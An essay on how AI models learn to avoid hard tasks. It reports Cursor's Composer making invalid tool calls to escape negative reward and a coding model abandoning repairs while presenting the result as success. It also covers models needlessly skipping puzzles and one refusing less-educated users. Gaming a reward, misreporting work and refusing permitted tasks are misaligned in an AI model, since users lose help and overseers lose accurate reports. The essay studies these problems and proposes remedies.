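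They also work out what the threshold should be if the aim is to save programmers' time. A suggestion is worth showing when

p > (time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code − time to edit the suggestion).

Suppose a programmer needs 3 seconds to check a one-line suggestion, 15 seconds to write the line unaided and 3 seconds to tidy the suggested version. Ignoring the wait for the suggestion, showing it saves time on average if the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. For a long function that takes 20 seconds to check, 300 to write and 100 to tidy, the threshold is 10 percent. A model with a fixed 25 percent threshold would hide a long suggestion with a 15 percent chance of acceptance, although showing it would save 10 seconds on average. As with Anna and Ben, the chance of success is a poor measure of how much help would gain. Mozannar and colleagues found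 the times too hard to predict, so their method relies mainly on the chance of acceptance.

### Rewarding acceptance favours short suggestions

A coding assistant can also raise its acceptance rate by doing only the easy part of a task. GitHub originally designed Copilot to get the highest acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many of the suggested characters programmers accept and keep. An early version of a newer model, trained by reinforcement learning, then wrote too much, padding its code with comments, so GitHub began to penalise unnecessary ones.

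GitHub gives no figures for the original problem, but an experiment by Mozannar and colleagues supports its concern. They took 164 programming problems with correct solutions and split each solution at every possible point, from the first word or symbol to the complete code. Their acceptance model scored each beginning as a suggestion. When the programmer had written the first one to three lines, the top-scoring suggestion for more than 60 of the problems fell within the first fifth of the solution. For at least 40 problems, it was only the first word or symbol. Every candidate was correct, and the complete solution would usually have saved the most work. However, the acceptance model had learned only from Copilot's own suggestions, so it may have picked up a bias already present in them.

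### Broken tool calls and convenient questions

The clearest case of a deployed AI system avoiding hard tasks is Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands itself. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains it on real work. Cursor releases a version, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model and releases it again, sometimes within five hours.

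To read a file or run a command, Cursor's AI model Composer has to write an instruction in an exact format, known as a tool call. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward. Training made failed attempts less likely but didn't discourage invalid calls, so invalid calls could replace failed attempts on hard tasks. Cursor's engineers fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the training data and counting them as bad results.

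The effect resembles exception reporting by British family doctors, with the important difference that no rule said which tasks qualified for exclusion.

Composer's second habit was to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor could not simply treat these questions as failures, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never made asking worse than editing, and without a correction the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. The engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share, though they do not say exactly how.

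This is good evidence that training can produce avoidance, because the engineers could see both the reward and the behaviour, and they were reporting something unflattering about their own product. They did not report how often either behaviour occurred or which users it affected.

Cursor reports that in a test against the previous version, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. If the first figure is a share of the edits made, an agent could improve it just by avoiding risky edits, so Cursor also needs to track how often Composer makes edits.

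Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because real users want the work done. This argument is only partly convincing. Broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but that annoyance could not affect the training while Cursor was discarding the examples that contained them.

### Skipping puzzles and abandoning repairs

Small experiments have found similar behaviour in general-purpose models. In one informal test, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and a version of Llama each received 20 very hard maths puzzles. Each right answer earned one point, with no penalty for wrong ones. In most rounds the models could skip up to ten puzzles for no points. Skipping could never raise the score, yet the models typically skipped two or three puzzles, usually the ones they rated hardest. When they could not skip, they attempted all 20.

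A base version of Llama, not yet trained on human ratings, skipped none. The experimenter concluded that such training teaches models to avoid being wrong even when errors carry no penalty. But the models that skipped puzzles may have responded as if there were a hidden penalty or as if they were supposed to use the skips, and Llama may have skipped none because base models often ignore instructions. Monday, a sarcastic version of ChatGPT, also skipped none, although it had presumably been through similar training. The test included only one base model, and the puzzles were so hard that skipping probably lost few points.

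Another experiment used Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model for programming. Its task was to add an automatic check that blocks any saved change while the code contains type errors, which are places where a program uses the wrong kind of data. It then had to fix the errors and save its work. The experimenters varied the number of errors already in the code and ran each version 100 times:

| Errors in the code | Runs that gave up | Of these, runs that repaired nothing | Median steps before giving up |
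|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 | 56 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 | 20 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 | 17 |

The model was much less likely to start the repairs when there were more errors. In at least one run, it presented the blocked save as proof that the new check worked, without mentioning that it had skipped the repairs.

The experimenters then took the version with 258 errors and changed only what they told the model about grading. The model began a genuine repair in 1 run out of 100 when told that only a complete repair would count, and in 41 when promised credit in proportion to the errors fixed. None of those 41 runs finished the repair, although one got down to a single remaining error. The two grading rules differ much as a pass mark and a growth measure do in schools.

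The experiment has considerable limits. It tested one fairly small model that does not reason at length before acting, and the model had at most 100 steps, too few for most complete repairs of 258 errors. The experimenters also never delivered any reward, so they showed that the model responds to a described grading rule, not that training under that rule would have the same effect.

### When declining is a skill

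Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that some reluctance is useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, they offered models a series of programming contracts. A model earned $1 for a success, lost $1 for a failure and got nothing for declining. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, the same as if it declined them all. If it accepted only the tasks it could do, it would average 50 cents per contract offered.

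All the models overestimated their chances of success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many it accepted, and its profits stayed near zero. The models that improved did so mainly by declining more often, and became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. Nearly all the models' choices fitted the threshold rule, given their own estimates of success.

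A model can avoid hard tasks only as well as it can recognise them. Most of the models in this study, which were current in 2025 or earlier, recognised hard tasks better than chance, but not well. Recognising them better would let a model decline hopeless tasks, but would also help it protect its score by avoiding hard ones, as a skilled surgeon can.

### Whether models prefer easy tasks

The evidence is mixed on whether models prefer easier tasks when there is no threshold or penalty. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own goals in a game about brewing potions. Some recipes had two ingredients and others had four. The 175 people who played the game chose the easier potions 61 percent of the time. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose them more often, but Gemini 2.5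 Pro's choices were similar to people's.

GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B also tended to repeat recipes they had already solved. They succeeded more often than people while they could choose which recipes to try, then did much worse on a surprise test of every potion. A high success rate on tasks a model chose can therefore overstate what it has learned. The game offered no payment and was little like office work, so it cannot show how these models treat a customer's request.

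Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has asked its models to choose between pairs of tasks. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* reports the company's finding that Claude Opus 4 weakly preferred easier tasks to harder ones. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, seems to lean toward harder tasks. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 report on that model, its choices among 3,600 tasks had the highest correlation with difficulty of any model tested, and it preferred tasks that called for independent exploration. Training therefore doesn't inevitably produce a preference for easy work. These stated choices also don't establish how hard a model will work on the tasks it gets.

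### Worse answers for some users

A model that cannot choose its users can still serve them unequally. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of an imaginary user, and varied the user's education, command of English and country.

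On 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models gave significantly fewer correct answers to less-educated users and to non-native speakers than when given no biography. On 1,000 science questions, the drops in accuracy were smaller, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant. Claude refused almost 11 percent of questions from less-educated foreign users, compared with 3.61 percent when given no biography. The other two models refused these users no more often than usual.

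Some of Claude's refusals suggest misplaced caution. In one, it declined to answer because the terms seemed too technical for someone from a small village and it did not want to mislead them. It answered the same questions correctly for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may discourage models from answering when they might misinform someone. Such training could have led to skimping or dumping, but the study did not vary the training, so bias in the text the models learned from is an equally good explanation.

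The biographies were also exaggerated, since few people describe their village before asking a science question. Later studies use more natural differences. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote real requests for writing help at different levels of fluency and gave them to 34 open models. Response quality differed substantially between the least and most fluent versions. The models copied weaknesses of vocabulary and style but not spelling mistakes, so much of the gap may come from imitation rather than avoidance of hard users.

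*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on engineering questions in Persian and English, and found no detectable gap in total accuracy. Up to a fifth of the answers still switched between right and wrong when the language changed. Exam questions contain a lot of mathematics, which looks the same in both languages, so the similar overall accuracy may not hold for a request to help with a letter.

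### Answering only when confident

Many AI systems are designed to decline some cases. In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is high enough and leaves the other cases to a person. This normally raises overall accuracy on the cases it answers, but accuracy may not improve for the people for whom the model already works worst.

Suppose a model reads chest scans and has learned to rely partly on a mark left by one type of scanner, because in its training data that mark usually went with disease. For most patients the mark is a fair guide, but for a minority it misleads the model, which is then confidently wrong. The model declines the 20 scans in each hundred about which it is least confident:

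| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the model could decline | 90 of 100 (90%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Wrong answers among the 20 declined scans | 8 | 6 |
| Correct among the 80 scans it still reads | 78 (97.5%) | 56 (70%) |

Declining removes most of the majority's errors but doesn't improve accuracy for the minority, so the accuracy gap between them grows from 20 to 27.5 percentage points. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that this can happen. According to *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), the problem arises when a model relies on misleading cues, and a large gap before the model can decline is a warning sign. The suggested remedy is to train the model to do well on every group before letting it decline.

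A group can also be worse off if a model declines its cases more often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models tend to be least certain about groups that are rare in their training data. If the model declines those cases, a person has to decide without its help. This may protect patients if that person is a skilled radiologist with enough time, but it could harm them if the declined scans join a long queue.

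### Customer-service agents paid per resolution

Some companies now sell AI customer service agents at a price per result, so how they define a result directly affects their income. The table compares definitions from Intercom, Zendesk, HubSpot (*Understand the customer agent*) and Atlassian (*About customer service agent resolutions*). The first three charge for each result that meets their definition, while Atlassian tells customers to use its definition to track usage and plan for future billing changes.

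| Seller | What counts as a resolution | Examples of what does not |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom | After the agent's last answer, the customer says it helped or leaves without asking for more help | The customer asks for a person, or does not reply to a clarifying question |
| Zendesk | The customer does not follow up for 72 hours, and a language model judges the request resolved | A person takes over, or the conversation fails the check |
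| HubSpot | The agent shares a source or performs an action, and the customer does not ask for a person within 72 hours | The customer asks for a person in time |
| Atlassian | The agent gives a complete answer without a handoff, and a language model judges the request resolved | The agent says that it cannot help |

Intercom charges $0.99 for a resolution, even if the customer gave up in frustration. It charges nothing if the AI agent detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person, and it cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. HubSpot's decision on whether to charge is final after 72 hours, whatever the customer says later.

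Zendesk argues in an April 2026 article that rival sellers count as resolutions both abandoned chats and replies that sidestep the question. Zendesk has a commercial interest in this claim, but the published rules partly support it. Its own definition is stricter, although Zendesk still arranges the check that decides whether it gets paid.

These prices give sellers little reason to refuse hard customers. Suppose an agent's attempt costs the seller 10 cents and a failure carries no penalty. The seller then gains, on average, by letting the agent try any case it has more than about a 10 percent chance of resolving, which is almost all of them. The greater risk is that the agent keeps a customer who needs a person, since the seller usually earns nothing from a handoff.

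Intercom has reduced that incentive for some cases. Since March 2026 it has also charged when the agent completes a procedure that the client designed to end with a handoff to a person, such as collecting the details of a disputed payment. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) explains that full automation is not always appropriate. If the customer simply asks for a person, Intercom still earns nothing from the handoff.

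Intercom reports an average resolution rate of 67 percent. Clients can choose which conversations an agent receives, so a buyer cannot compare sellers' rates without knowing the case mix. None of these documents shows that a seller trains its agent on the billing rule or that an agent steers difficult customers away.

### What a developer can test that a hospital cannot

Training can produce the same pattern of refusals in a model that self-interest produces in professionals, even though the model has no career to protect. The company that owns the model does have income and a reputation to protect, and it may be slow to correct refusals that improve its published results.

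A developer can investigate refusals far more thoroughly than a health department can, because the system can log every request, including those that ended in a question or a broken tool call, and the developer can rerun the declined ones. Suppose a coding agent declines 1,000 requests in a week. The developer picks 200 at random, has the same model attempt each in an isolated copy of the code, and tests the results. If 10 attempts succeed, most of the refusals were reasonable. If 90 succeed, the agent could probably have completed about 450 of the 1,000 tasks.

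A developer can also run a model on the same task many times to measure its chance of success, which nobody can do for a single patient. The developer can give the old and new versions of a model the same requests, so that nobody mistakes a change in case mix for an improvement. The developer can then remove the option to decline for a random sample of harmless requests and see what happens to real users.

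A model that has to attempt a task may still make a poor attempt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, offer a way to look for this. They first measure how well a model does each part of a task separately, use the results to predict how well it could do the whole, and calculate

(actual result − result of random choices) / (predicted result − result of random choices).

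Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 centimetres on average, its measured abilities should allow 18, and it builds 17. Its score is two-thirds, because it gained 2 of the 3 centimetres that its abilities should add to the random average. Most of the models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they measured the blocks too few times. Instructions that encouraged the models helped only a little. A low score does not prove that a model withheld effort, because the model may lack the skill to combine several steps.

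Reruns have limits too. Many requests have no automatic check for success, and others depend on a conversation with a user who has since left. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Even a successful rerun does not measure how much the user would have gained from the model's help, because the user may have solved the problem alone or found help elsewhere.

### Which remedies carry over

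The easiest remedy to transfer from professional pay to AI systems is to count every case, whether or not the agent handled it, as Cursor did when it began scoring broken tool calls. Deciding what score to give a refusal is harder.

Suppose a success is worth +1, a failure −1 and a refusal d. The model then does better by attempting a task when

p ≥ (1 + d) / 2.

The threshold is 50 percent if d is 0 and 25 percent if d is −0.5. If the developer scores a refusal as −1, the same as a failure, the threshold is zero, and the model learns to attempt everything, even tasks it has no chance of completing. That might be tolerable for code suggestions, which a programmer can ignore, but it would be reckless for questions about drug doses, where a wrong answer can do much more harm than an admission of ignorance. When someone asks for help with a crime, refusing is the correct response and should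 be scored as a success.

No single value of d suits every task, so developers have to set it based on how much harm an error would do and how much the user would lose by getting no help. They need to take the same care with questions, because a question that prevents a mistaken edit is more valuable than one that only delays it.

Partial credit may help with long tasks, as the repair experiment suggests, but only if the partial result is useful. Fixing 200 of 258 errors leaves the next programmer with less to do, but a bank transfer that stops halfway may be worse than no transfer.

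Higher rewards for hard tasks are easier to design than higher payments for placing jobseekers who are hard to employ, because a developer can estimate a task's difficulty from how often other models succeed at it. The model in training cannot influence that estimate. If the reward depended on the model's own account of the difficulty, the model could learn to exaggerate, as an insurer might record extra diagnoses to be paid more.

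Some AI training methods also resemble percentile pay for teachers. They score each attempt against the same model's other attempts at the same task, so a task's difficulty alone doesn't lower the score. But the model can still score better by declining a task than by failing it. If seven attempts fail and score −1 each, and the model declines on the eighth and scores 0, the eighth gets the highest relative score.

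A duty to accept tasks is easy to impose on software, but it has the same weakness as it does for people, because the model can accept a task and do it badly. Confidential reporting has no obvious counterpart for a model, because a model has no public reputation, but it could reduce the pressure on the company that sells the model.

### The missing evidence on patients

Evidence from deployed systems is scarce. Cursor's account covers programmers, who notice quickly when an agent fails to edit their code, and it gives no rates. Most of the other evidence comes from games, puzzles and exam questions. None of the evidence shows whether deployed AI systems choose which patients to serve in order to improve their scores.

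A medical AI system could learn to avoid hard cases without refusing anyone. Suppose a clinic uses an AI assistant to invite patients for blood pressure checks, and its developer rewards it for the share of patients with an appointment whose blood pressure comes under control. The assistant could raise that share by sending fewer reminders to people who often miss their tablets. The log would contain no refusals, and the patients might never know that others had received more reminders.

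The clinic could not go back and repeat the year for those patients. It could use its list of everyone with high blood pressure to compare how often the assistant contacted each patient, and look up their later health whether or not they came in. It could also randomly assign some patients to a nurse who calls all of them, and count the strokes in both groups.
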